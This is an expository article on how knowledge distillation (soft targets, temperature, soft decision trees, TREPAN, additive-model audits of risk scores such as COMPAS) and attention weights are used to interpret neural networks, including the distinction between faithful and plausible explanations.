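# Model distillation and attention as routes to interpretable neural networks

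## What distillation and attention are, and what it means to understand a network

Knowledge distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Attention is a component of a neural network that gives each element of the input, such as each word of a sentence, a numerical weight, and then averages the elements using those weights. Researchers developed both techniques to make networks more accurate or reduce the computation they need, and later used both to study how a network reaches its outputs. The model trained by distillation can be one that people can read, such as a decision tree, and attention weights resemble a record of what the network took into account. How well either technique explains a network depends partly on what counts as understanding one, and researchers disagree about both that and the experiments.

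### Neural networks and their hidden units

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, or numbers that stand for the words of a sentence) and returns another list of numbers. Layers of hidden units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The weights are the network's parameters. A training procedure adjusts them in small steps, over many labelled examples, until the outputs come close to the labels.

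A network that sorts inputs into classes ends with one number per class, the logit. Logits can have any size and sign, so the network turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

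Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers can compute and inspect any aspect of the representations it forms. In that sense, researchers have a complete description of the trained network, but they lack a compact one.

Trying to describe a network compactly by writing down what each hidden unit does tends to fail, for reasons Frosst and Hinton (2017) explain in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. One can tell what causes a unit in the first hidden layer to activate, and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the output, but for the layers in between it is much harder to trace either causes or effects in meaningful terms. The effect of one unit also depends on what all the others in its layer are doing. And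 a deep network can depend for its accuracy on a very large number of weak statistical regularities, some of them accidents of the training sample, with nothing in the network to mark which ones are accidental. A survey by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), *Toward Transparent AI*, adds two problems. Some units respond to several unrelated features, so any single label for them is likely to be wrong or incomplete, and others contribute so little that engineers can remove them without harm.

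### Two techniques built for performance

Distillation began as a way to save computation. Averaging the predictions of many networks usually improves accuracy, but running all of them for every user takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained a large model or a group of models, then trained a small model to match its outputs. They credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student, although the paper calls them the "cumbersome" and "distilled" models. The teacher processes each input in a collection called the transfer set, and its full set of class probabilities becomes the student's training label, known as a soft target. A setting called the temperature can make these probabilities flatter. Training then adjusts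 the student's parameters until its own probabilities come close to the soft targets. The transfer set needs no human labels, because the teacher supplies the targets.

In Hinton and colleagues' view, the transfer is possible because a network's knowledge is better thought of as its learned mapping from inputs to outputs than as its particular parameter values. A model of another form could also carry that mapping. Frosst and Hinton used this idea for a different purpose, to build a model that copies the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way", one that a person can follow. Their student was a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short sequence of tests on the input.

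Attention came out of machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and generated the translation from that, and their output got sharply worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for each source word instead. Before producing each word of the translation, their network computes non-negative weights over the source positions that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. The better of their two attention models showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. The use of attention as explanation also dates from this paper, which introduced the technique to translation. They displayed the weights as a grid of grey squares, with source words along one side and translated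 words along the other, and read off which source positions the network had treated as more important for each output word.

Researchers also used attention to improve performance in image recognition. *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, 2014) describes a network that reads house numbers in street photographs through a sequence of small crops, choosing the location of each crop as it goes. On tightly cropped photographs, the best version misread 3.9% of the numbers, barely fewer than the 3.96% misread by the strongest conventional network, but it needed less computation. On larger, more loosely cropped images, the error rates were 4.46% and 5.60%. This kind of attention selects locations instead of spreading weights over all of them. The debate about explanation concerns the weighted kind, which soon became a standard part of networks that process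 language.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A decision tree or a set of attention weights can be a convincing explanation of a network without being true of it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, engineers could train a second network on explanations written by people, and use it to give reasons for a classifier's decisions. The reasons may read well, but nothing in the training guarantees that they match what the classifier computed. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in a case like Jacovi and Goldberg's example, where a judge sees a prediction that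 a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Attention weights can give a convincing explanation of a network's output without showing what the network relied on. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes a review that calls a film a waste of time. The paper's sentiment classifier gives the review a score of 0.01, almost certainly negative, and when each word is shaded by its attention weight, "waste" stands out. Suppose the review had also named the film, and nearly every review of that film in the training data was hostile. A network could learn to give a low score based on the title alone. The shading might still fall on "waste", and a reader would find it convincing because a person would have picked the same word. The mistake would come to light only when someone praised the film and the classifier marked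 the praise as negative.

The title is hypothetical, but simple classifiers do learn shortcuts like this. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a word-counting model to a set of film reviews. In that model, the name "Spielberg" was strong evidence of a good review, and "Seagal", an actor known for martial-arts films, was stronger evidence of a bad one than the word "failure". Such a model has a coefficient for each word, which anyone can look up. A deep network has no such list of coefficients, and finding a correlation in its training data does not show that the network uses it.

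Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this gap directly in *UNMASK*. They searched training data for surface patterns associated with a particular label, had a language model rewrite inputs to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and measured how far the classifier's probabilities moved. When the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the language network BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same task data, relied on only six. For sentiment, they found no pattern that the networks exploited. The film title is therefore best read as an example of what could go wrong rather than what sentiment networks usually do.

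People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They conclude that human ratings of explanations should not be used to test faithfulness. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected what the model did.

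Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree rather than as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from it on some inputs, and a critic can always find one. They would instead ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. Their definitions are still used, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds the earlier frameworks vague about how to apply them and proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as graded and would credit an explanation in proportion to the predictions it gets right. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*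 (2026), current tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent if a person can follow how it works. Post-hoc explanations, such as written justifications, heat maps and lists of similar past cases, draw further information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton adds that the division is not absolute.

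Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the algorithm that trained it. A whole model is transparent if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that, by this standard, a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The parts are transparent if each has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a tree picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. But that meaning can change with the model's other inputs. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators such as old age. A training algorithm is transparent if, for instance, researchers can prove that it will converge to a single solution, as they can for linear models but not for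 deep networks.

Post-hoc methods can explain a model without reducing its accuracy. But Lipton warns that people may end up optimising explanations to satisfy an audience. He compares this to admissions officers who attribute their decisions to "leadership" or "originality" to disguise discrimination.

Distillation can produce either an inherently interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation, depending on how the student is used. Frosst and Hinton meant their tree to replace the network, so that anyone reading the tree would be reading the model that made the decision. If the network stays in use and the tree only explains it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and can be wrong about the network, however easy it is to read. Attention is harder to classify. The weights are part of the computation, which led some researchers to call attention "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg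 reply that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has tested it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, classify reading attention weights as post-hoc explanation because it involves observing a trained network without intervening to test what causes what.

### One prediction or the whole model

Explanations also differ in how much of a model they cover. The coefficients of a linear model apply to every input, while a local explanation may apply only to one. Lipton's example of a local explanation is the saliency map, which marks the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. He warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Attention weights are also local because the network computes a new set for each input, so a heat map for one review may not apply to the next.

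A distilled student is meant to reproduce the teacher's whole mapping from inputs to outputs, but there is evidence that the two match only on the kinds of input on which someone has compared them. The path from a tree's root to one leaf explains a single decision, and the full set of branches explains them all. Other methods fit a simple model to a network only near one input. Frosst and Hinton object that these methods require a new model for every region of interest.

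### From readable students and attention weights to claims about the network

The argument for distillation as a route to understanding is that the student is readable and agrees with the teacher, so understanding the student means understanding the teacher. Researchers usually measure agreement by fidelity, which is how often, or how closely, the student's outputs match the teacher's. Inferring matching reasoning from matching outputs requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They note that researchers rely on this assumption, but leave open whether it is valid. Disagreement with the teacher counts against the student as an explanation, but agreement is weaker evidence, because a student can give the same answers by other means, as Frosst and Hinton intended their tree to do.

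With attention, the inference is that if the model attended to a word, that word caused the output. Jain and Wallace found this inference implicit in much of the literature and knew of no formal test of it before their own. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains an output depends on what one means by an explanation. One difficulty with the inference is that each vector averaged in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation network carries information about the entire sentence, with a strong focus on the words near its position. In a sentiment classifier of similar design, a heavy weight at the position of "waste" could therefore also let through the influence of a film title a few words earlier.

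## What the teacher's soft targets pass to the student

A student learns about its teacher only from the teacher's outputs on the transfer set, so what it can learn depends on how much information those outputs contain and on how training makes the student match them.

The procedure is older than the name "distillation". Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, wanted to make ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers small and fast enough for devices such as hearing aids. According to Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, they gathered or generated a large amount of unlabelled data, labelled it with the ensemble, and trained a single neural network on it. Hinton and colleagues kept this procedure and added the temperature, which controls how much of the teacher's output has a real effect on the student.

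### Temperature

The temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Suppose a teacher receives a photograph of a car and produces logits of 6 for car, 3 for truck and 0 for carrot. Its probabilities at three temperatures are:

| Temperature | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
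| 5 | 0.541 | 0.297 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.384 | 0.331 | 0.285 |

An ordinary label for this photograph would be 1 for car and 0 for truck and carrot, which doesn't show that truck is a more reasonable mistake than carrot. The teacher's probabilities at $T = 1$ do show this, since truck is about 20 times as probable as carrot, but both are so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. At $T = 5$ they are large enough to affect it.

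Hinton and colleagues give a more extreme example from handwritten digits. For one image of a 2, a confident teacher might assign a probability of one in a million to its being a 3 and one in a billion to its being a 7. For another image of a 2, the two probabilities might be swapped. Both images have the same label, but the ratio between these two tiny probabilities distinguishes them in the teacher's output.

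### The two-part loss

For each input in the transfer set, training compares the soft targets $p_i$ with the student's probabilities $q_i$, both at the same temperature. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

When the correct labels are available, it helps to train on them as well. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, write the combined loss as

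$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\, q(1)\big) + \alpha\, T^2\, H\big(p(T),\, q(T)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the correct label, the number in brackets is the temperature, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the label and the teacher. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with considerably less weight on the labels than on the soft targets. They kept the labels because a small student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, and it helps if its errors are in the direction of the right answer.

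At $T = 1$, the formula reduces to a single cross-entropy against a blend of the label and the soft targets. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the target for car in the example rises from 0.950 to 0.955, and the target for truck falls from 0.047 to 0.043. The shift is small here because the teacher is right. Where the teacher is wrong, the label pushes the student to disagree with it, which helps accuracy but makes the student less useful for explaining the teacher.

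*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) still gives this combination as the standard loss. For language models, it lists versions that work on single tokens (words or parts of words), on whole sequences, or on written rationales.

### Why the soft term is multiplied by T squared

Training adjusts the student in proportion to the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each of the student's logits changes. Let $z_i$ be the student's logits, $v_i$ the teacher's, and $N$ the number of classes. The gradient of the soft-target term is

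$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $e^{z_i/T}$ is close to $1 + z_i/T$. The student's probabilities are then approximately

$$q_i \approx \frac{1 + z_i/T}{N + \sum_j z_j/T}$$

and the teacher's follow the same formula with $v$ in place of $z$. If the logits for each input sum to zero, both denominators are simply $N$, so $q_i - p_i$ is about $(z_i - v_i)/(NT)$ and the gradient becomes

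$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

Raising the temperature shrinks the gradient in two ways. Dividing the logits by $T$ makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the logits, and flattening both distributions brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Multiplying the gradient by $T^2$ cancels both effects, so researchers can try different temperatures without changing the balance between soft targets and labels. For an untrained student that gives all three classes in the car example a logit of 0, the gradient for car is about −0.041 at $T = 5$ and −0.0026 at $T = 20$, a sixteenfold drop. After multiplication by $T^2$, the values are −1.04 and −1.02.

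Apart from the constant factor, $z_i - v_i$ is the gradient of the squared difference between the logits, $\frac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$. At high temperatures, distillation therefore amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly. Ba and Caruana had already used this method in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* to train shallow networks to imitate deep ones. According to Papamakarios, they found it more effective than matching probabilities.

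The assumption that the logits sum to zero does not hold in practice. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that the sum of the student's logits moved further from zero as the temperature rose. They rederived the limit without the assumption and obtained an extra term, which allows all the student's logits to shift up or down together. Such a shift does not change any probability, so the student still has to match the differences between the teacher's logits.

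At the other extreme, as $T$ approaches 0, they show that the gradient depends only on whether the teacher and student rank the same class first. The temperature therefore determines how much of the teacher's output the student has to copy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their smallest student scored 72.7% without a teacher, 72.9% with soft targets at $T = 1$ and 75.2% at $T = 20$. For some larger students, changing the temperature between 3 and 20 made little difference.

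Hinton and colleagues found that a higher temperature can be worse for a very small student. Temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best for a student with 30 units in each hidden layer, while anything above 8 gave similar results with 300 or more units. They reason that the teacher's training barely constrains its very negative logits, so these may be mostly noise, and a student with little capacity does better to ignore them. *Adaptive Temperature Based on Logits Correlation in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reviews several later methods that adjust the temperature during training.

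### What a student learned about digits it never saw

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. To keep it from fitting chance patterns in the training set, they randomly switched off units during training (dropout), limited the size of the weights and shifted the images by up to two pixels. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained without these measures, made 146.

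The same small network made only 74 errors when it also had to match the teacher's soft targets at $T = 20$. In *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides on this work, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean specify that it trained on the labels and soft targets together. It never trained on shifted images, and they conclude that the soft targets passed on what the teacher had learned from them. But the network with 146 errors had no safeguard against overfitting, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement a more ordinary safeguard would have produced.

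Their next experiment is harder to explain that way. They removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the teacher had trained on 3s but the student never saw one. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it still recognised about 87% of those threes. Most of the errors occurred because its bias for 3, a constant that the network adds to that class's logit, was much too low. After the researchers raised the bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, only 14 of them on 3s. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so the 109 is somewhat optimistic, but the 206 does not depend on that choice.

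A student trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test images wrong. Lowering its biases for those two digits, again by the amount that worked best on the test set, reduced this to 13.2%.

The likely explanation is that the teacher assigns a higher probability to 3 when an image of another digit looks more like a 3. To match these probabilities, the student has to learn to detect features that 3s also have.

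Researchers have disputed whether similarities between classes are the reason soft targets improve accuracy. Kim, Oh and colleagues report that distillation still helped when Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities for every class except the top one. Yuan and colleagues got improvements from teachers that were poorly trained or smaller than the student. They argued that soft targets act mainly as label smoothing, a standard technique that takes a little probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others. Label smoothing is equivalent to distilling from a teacher that gives every class the same probability on every input.

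Given these results, a gain in accuracy alone does not show that the student has learned the teacher's similarities between classes. But label smoothing cannot explain how the student learned to recognize 3s without seeing any in training. If the target for 3 had been the same on every image, the student could not have learned what a 3 looks like.

Soft targets can also make up for a lack of training data. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recognition network on 3% of their recordings. With ordinary labels, it correctly classified at most 44.5% of short stretches of audio before its accuracy fell sharply. With soft targets from a network trained on all the recordings, it reached 57.0%, close to that network's 58.9%.

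### Which classes the teacher treats as similar

A person can also learn about the teacher from the same probabilities. *Dark knowledge* shows them for several images of a 2: one resembles a 1 and little else, another resembles a 4 and a 7, and a third resembles 0, 3, 7 and 8. The similarities therefore describe individual images as well as classes. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that several high probabilities can also indicate that an image lies close to a boundary between classes.

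Hinton and colleagues also looked for similarities across a whole dataset. They wanted to train specialist networks on groups of classes that a network with 15,000 image classes often confused. To find these groups without using correct labels, they recorded which classes tended to receive high probabilities together and clustered the classes on that basis. One cluster contained tea party, Easter, bridal shower and baby shower. Another contained several kinds of bridge, along with viaduct and chimney, and a third consisted of car models such as the Toyota Corolla E100 and the Opel Astra.

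The clusters show which classes the network confuses but not why. It may group chimneys with bridges because of their shape, their brickwork or the sky behind them, and the probabilities would look the same in each case. To find out, someone would have to alter the images and see how the probabilities change.

Soft targets can also transmit information that nobody could read from them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who gave an MNIST teacher three extra outputs that did not stand for any digit. A student that learned to match only those three outputs then classified more than 50% of the test images correctly, against about 10% for guessing. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the training steps that brought the student closer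 to the teacher's extra outputs also tended, weakly but consistently, to improve its recognition of digits. Inspecting the targets therefore does not reliably reveal everything a student network will learn from them.

### Knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs

Ensembles are the clearest case for the view that a network's knowledge is its input-output mapping. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which correctly classified 61.1% of the stretches of audio. A single network the same size as one of the ten, distilled from the average, reached 60.8%. The student learned from the averaged output, since the ten networks had no common set of hidden units for it to copy. In their slides, Hinton and colleagues advise readers to forget how the ensemble works inside and "focus on the function".

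Papamakarios formally defines the teacher as a function $t(x)$ and the student as a function $f(x \mid \theta)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the average disagreement between the two over inputs from a chosen source. The layers and units of either model do not appear in the formula, so the student can take any form that the training method can handle. If training proceeds in small steps, the student's output must change smoothly with its parameters, and a decision tree can be designed to meet this requirement.

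The average covers only the chosen inputs, and Papamakarios measured how much this choice matters. He distilled an ensemble of 30 digit classifiers, which was 98.7% accurate, into a network with a tenth as many hidden units as each classifier. The student was 97.5% accurate when the transfer set consisted of MNIST images and 92.0% accurate when it consisted of random noise.

Even a student that agreed with its teacher on every input could compute its answers differently, much as one program can add up the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time and another can calculate $n(n+1)/2$. A loss that compares only outputs would be the same for both programs. Ba and Caruana's shallow networks are close to a real example. They performed about as well as deep convolutional networks at recognising speech sounds and small images, although a shallow network cannot carry out the long series of steps that a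 deep one does. The image result should be treated with some caution. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) revisited it because the original experiment did not compare the shallow students with state-of-the-art convolutional networks or limit them to a similar number of parameters.

In practice, students do learn more from their teachers than the right answers, though the loss doesn't guarantee it. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a student can come to resemble its teacher in how it locates objects in an image, which deliberately altered images fool it, and which changes to an image it ignores.

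Researchers can also train the student to match more than the teacher's outputs. Papamakarios trained students to match the slope of the teacher's function, meaning how each output changes when the input changes slightly. With a tenth of the MNIST training images, this raised accuracy from 94.6% to 96.4%, but with all the images it did worse than ordinary distillation. Slopes are still part of the teacher's input-output mapping, whereas FitNets, which he also describes, uses the teacher's hidden layers, training the student so that its own hidden layers can predict some of them. This requires a student with hidden layers, which a decision tree or a list of rules does not have.

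## Students simple enough to read

Since a student can take almost any form, researchers can choose one that people can follow. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide, uses "model distillation" for any method that trains a transparent model to mimic a network's input-output behaviour, and treats Hinton and colleagues' procedure as one version. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) points out that a student such as a decision tree is limited by its form rather than its size. The tree has to express, as a series of branches, a function that the teacher computes with continuous weights. A larger tree can match the teacher more closely but is harder to read.

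### The soft decision tree

An ordinary decision tree sends each input either left or right at every node. In Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree, each inner node $i$ instead computes a probability of going right:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and $w_i$ is the node's filter, which has one weight for each number in the input. Like a hidden unit, the node computes a weighted sum of its input and adds a constant $b_i$. The function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns the sum into a probability, and a larger $\beta$ pushes that probability closer to 0 or 1. A sum of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 when $\beta = 5$. Because a small change to a filter changes these probabilities only slightly, training can adjust the tree in small steps, as it does with a neural network.

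During training, each leaf learns one set of class probabilities $Q^\ell$, which it then outputs for every input that reaches it. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" for this reason. The probability $P^\ell(x)$ that input $x$ reaches leaf $\ell$ is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it. If an input goes right with probability 0.9 and then left with probability 0.8, it reaches the leaf at the end of that path with probability 0.72.

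The loss is the cross-entropy between each leaf's probabilities and the target, weighted by the probability of reaching the leaf:

$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q_k^\ell$$

This follows the paper's description in words. The printed formula takes a further logarithm of the sum, which is undefined because the sum is never positive. The target $T$ combines the correct label with the teacher's soft targets. Training moves the probabilities at the likely leaves towards the target and adjusts the filters to send the input to leaves that already fit the target. Most tree-building methods choose one split at a time, but this one fixes the tree's size in advance and trains all the nodes together.

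Left to itself, this training tended to get stuck. A node would send almost everything to one side, where the slope of $\sigma$ is so close to zero that training could hardly change the node any further. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. They first compute the average probability of going right at node $i$, counting each input in proportion to its probability $P^i(x)$ of reaching the node:

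$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_x P^i(x)\,p_i(x)}{\sum_x P^i(x)}$$

The penalty is then

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big[0.5 \log \alpha_i + 0.5 \log(1-\alpha_i)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. A node that splits its inputs evenly adds $0.69\lambda$, and one that splits them 99 to 1 adds $2.31\lambda$. Near the leaves an even split can be wrong, since a node may have only two classes left to separate and one may be much more common. Halving the penalty at each level down improved accuracy. So did averaging $\alpha_i$ over more training batches for the lower nodes, which see few examples in each batch.

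A trained tree can answer by averaging the probabilities at all its leaves, weighted by how likely the input is to reach each one, or by using only the leaf the input is most likely to reach. Averaging is slightly more accurate, but explaining any one answer then involves every filter in the tree, and a tree of depth 8 has 255. Frosst and Hinton use the most likely leaf, so the explanation is the eight filters on the path to that leaf and the direction taken at each.

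The tests used a tree of depth 8 on MNIST, another of depth 8 on Connect4 (board positions labelled with the game's final result), and one of depth 9 on Letter (numerical measurements of printed capital letters).

| Task | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

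Distillation helped on all three tasks. It closed about half the gap to the teacher on MNIST, but only about a sixth on Letter, where the teacher was a group of networks. Even on MNIST, the distilled tree made about four times as many errors as the network. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, which is how often the tree and its teacher gave the same answer.

Frosst and Hinton concluded from the filter at the root of the Connect4 tree that there are two types of game, one with pieces placed at the edges of the board and one with pieces placed in the centre. They reason that the two types progress differently enough for the tree to benefit from separating them first. They drew this conclusion by eye from one picture and did not test it on the games themselves.

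### Reading a path of eight filters

The tree that Frosst and Hinton display for MNIST has a depth of only 4, and parts of it are easy to follow. One node near the bottom only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter picks out the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

The tree that reached 96.76% is harder to read. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a path through eight nodes involves eight filters with 6,272 weights in total. A person can view the filters as eight pictures, but each branch depends on a weighted sum over the whole image, and many faint weights can together outweigh the few that stand out. Filters near the root also have to separate groups of several digits, and the digits in a group may not share any shape that a person could name. The tree is not transparent by Lipton's standard, which requires that a person be able to work through every calculation in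 a reasonable time. It is still simpler than the network in one respect, because every node works directly on the pixels rather than on the output of earlier layers.

Simpler nodes make the tree less accurate. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained ordinary trees, where each node compares a single input number with a threshold, to predict a teacher network's logits. On MNIST, with a teacher that was 99.25% accurate, the student reached 81.25% at depth 8 and 86.55% at depth 10, about one to two percentage points better than ordinary trees of the same depth trained on the labels. They stopped at depth 10 because they considered deeper trees extremely hard for people to understand. Removing the limit raised accuracy only to 88.28%. A test on one pixel is easy to carry out, but its result reveals little about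 a digit's shape. Single tests make more sense when each input number has its own meaning, as in Connect4, where it records who occupies a square. On that dataset, the student reached 73.42% at depth 10, against 86.62% for its teacher.

### Growing a tree by querying the network

The idea of turning a network into a tree is older than the soft targets that Frosst and Hinton used. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a tree using only the class the network predicts for each input. Each split in a tree divides the training data, so the splits near the bottom rest on very few examples. TREPAN was meant to solve this problem by using the network to label new inputs, which provides an unlimited supply of examples.

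TREPAN first replaces the training labels with the network's predictions. Before choosing a split, it makes sure it has at least 1,000 examples at that node, generating new ones if necessary. It picks random values for each feature, following how often they occur in the training data, and keeps to the conditions that an input must meet to reach the node. The network then labels these new examples. TREPAN expands first whichever node offers the most room for improvement, measured as

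$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $n$ and fidelity is the tree's fidelity on those inputs. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. One that 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05 and comes first. Each split can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three symptoms". A branch ends when almost all its examples belong to one class, and the whole tree stops growing at 15 inner nodes.

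On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the network was 84.5% accurate and the TREPAN tree 81.8%, while a standard tree trained on the labels reached 71.0%. The TREPAN tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. In recognising DNA that codes for proteins, TREPAN trees had an average of 10 inner nodes and standard trees 155, although TREPAN's splits were more complex. Agreement with the network was lowest, at 85.7%, for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The networks were small by current standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. Because TREPAN models each feature separately, some of the inputs it uses to query the network may combine values that never occur together, so part of the tree may describe how the network treats unrealistic cases.

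Queries alone may not be enough for an efficient method with guarantees. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm for distilling networks into trees. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, which is faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries, but it has to use the network's internal structure as well as its outputs.

### Additive students and risk scores

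An additive model predicts an outcome by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, and sometimes from pairs of features:

$$g(y) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the prediction, $c$ is a constant and $g$ converts the prediction to the scale on which the contributions add up. Each $f_i$ can have any shape, so risk might fall with age up to 60 and then rise. A person can read the model by looking at one graph per feature. Two additive models are also easy to compare, by subtracting one model's graph from the other's for each feature, while there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another.

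*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses this property to audit risk scores whose workings are secret or unclear. Auditors need only past cases that record each person's features, score and eventual outcome. They do not have to query the teacher, which need not be a neural network. They train one additive model to reproduce the scores and another, on the same cases and features, to predict the outcomes. If the first model adds more risk for some feature value than the second, the score may overstate the risk for people with that value. If a score does not rise steadily with the observed risk, the auditors first rescale it so that the two models are comparable.

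The researchers began with scores they already knew something about. One was a simple published score for weapon possession, which adds 3 points for one circumstance of a police stop and 1 point for each of two others. The student recovered these three numbers exactly and gave everything else zero. Another was a Chicago Police score that used 8 of the 16 features in the released data. The student, trained with all 16, gave no importance to the 8 that the police said they had not used, including race and sex.

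Tan and colleagues then examined COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The number of previous offences had a very similar effect on predicted risk in the student trained on the score and the model trained on actual outcomes. But the student assigned more risk to African Americans and women, and less to white defendants and men, than the outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may reflect historical discrimination, so a score that matches them is not necessarily fair.

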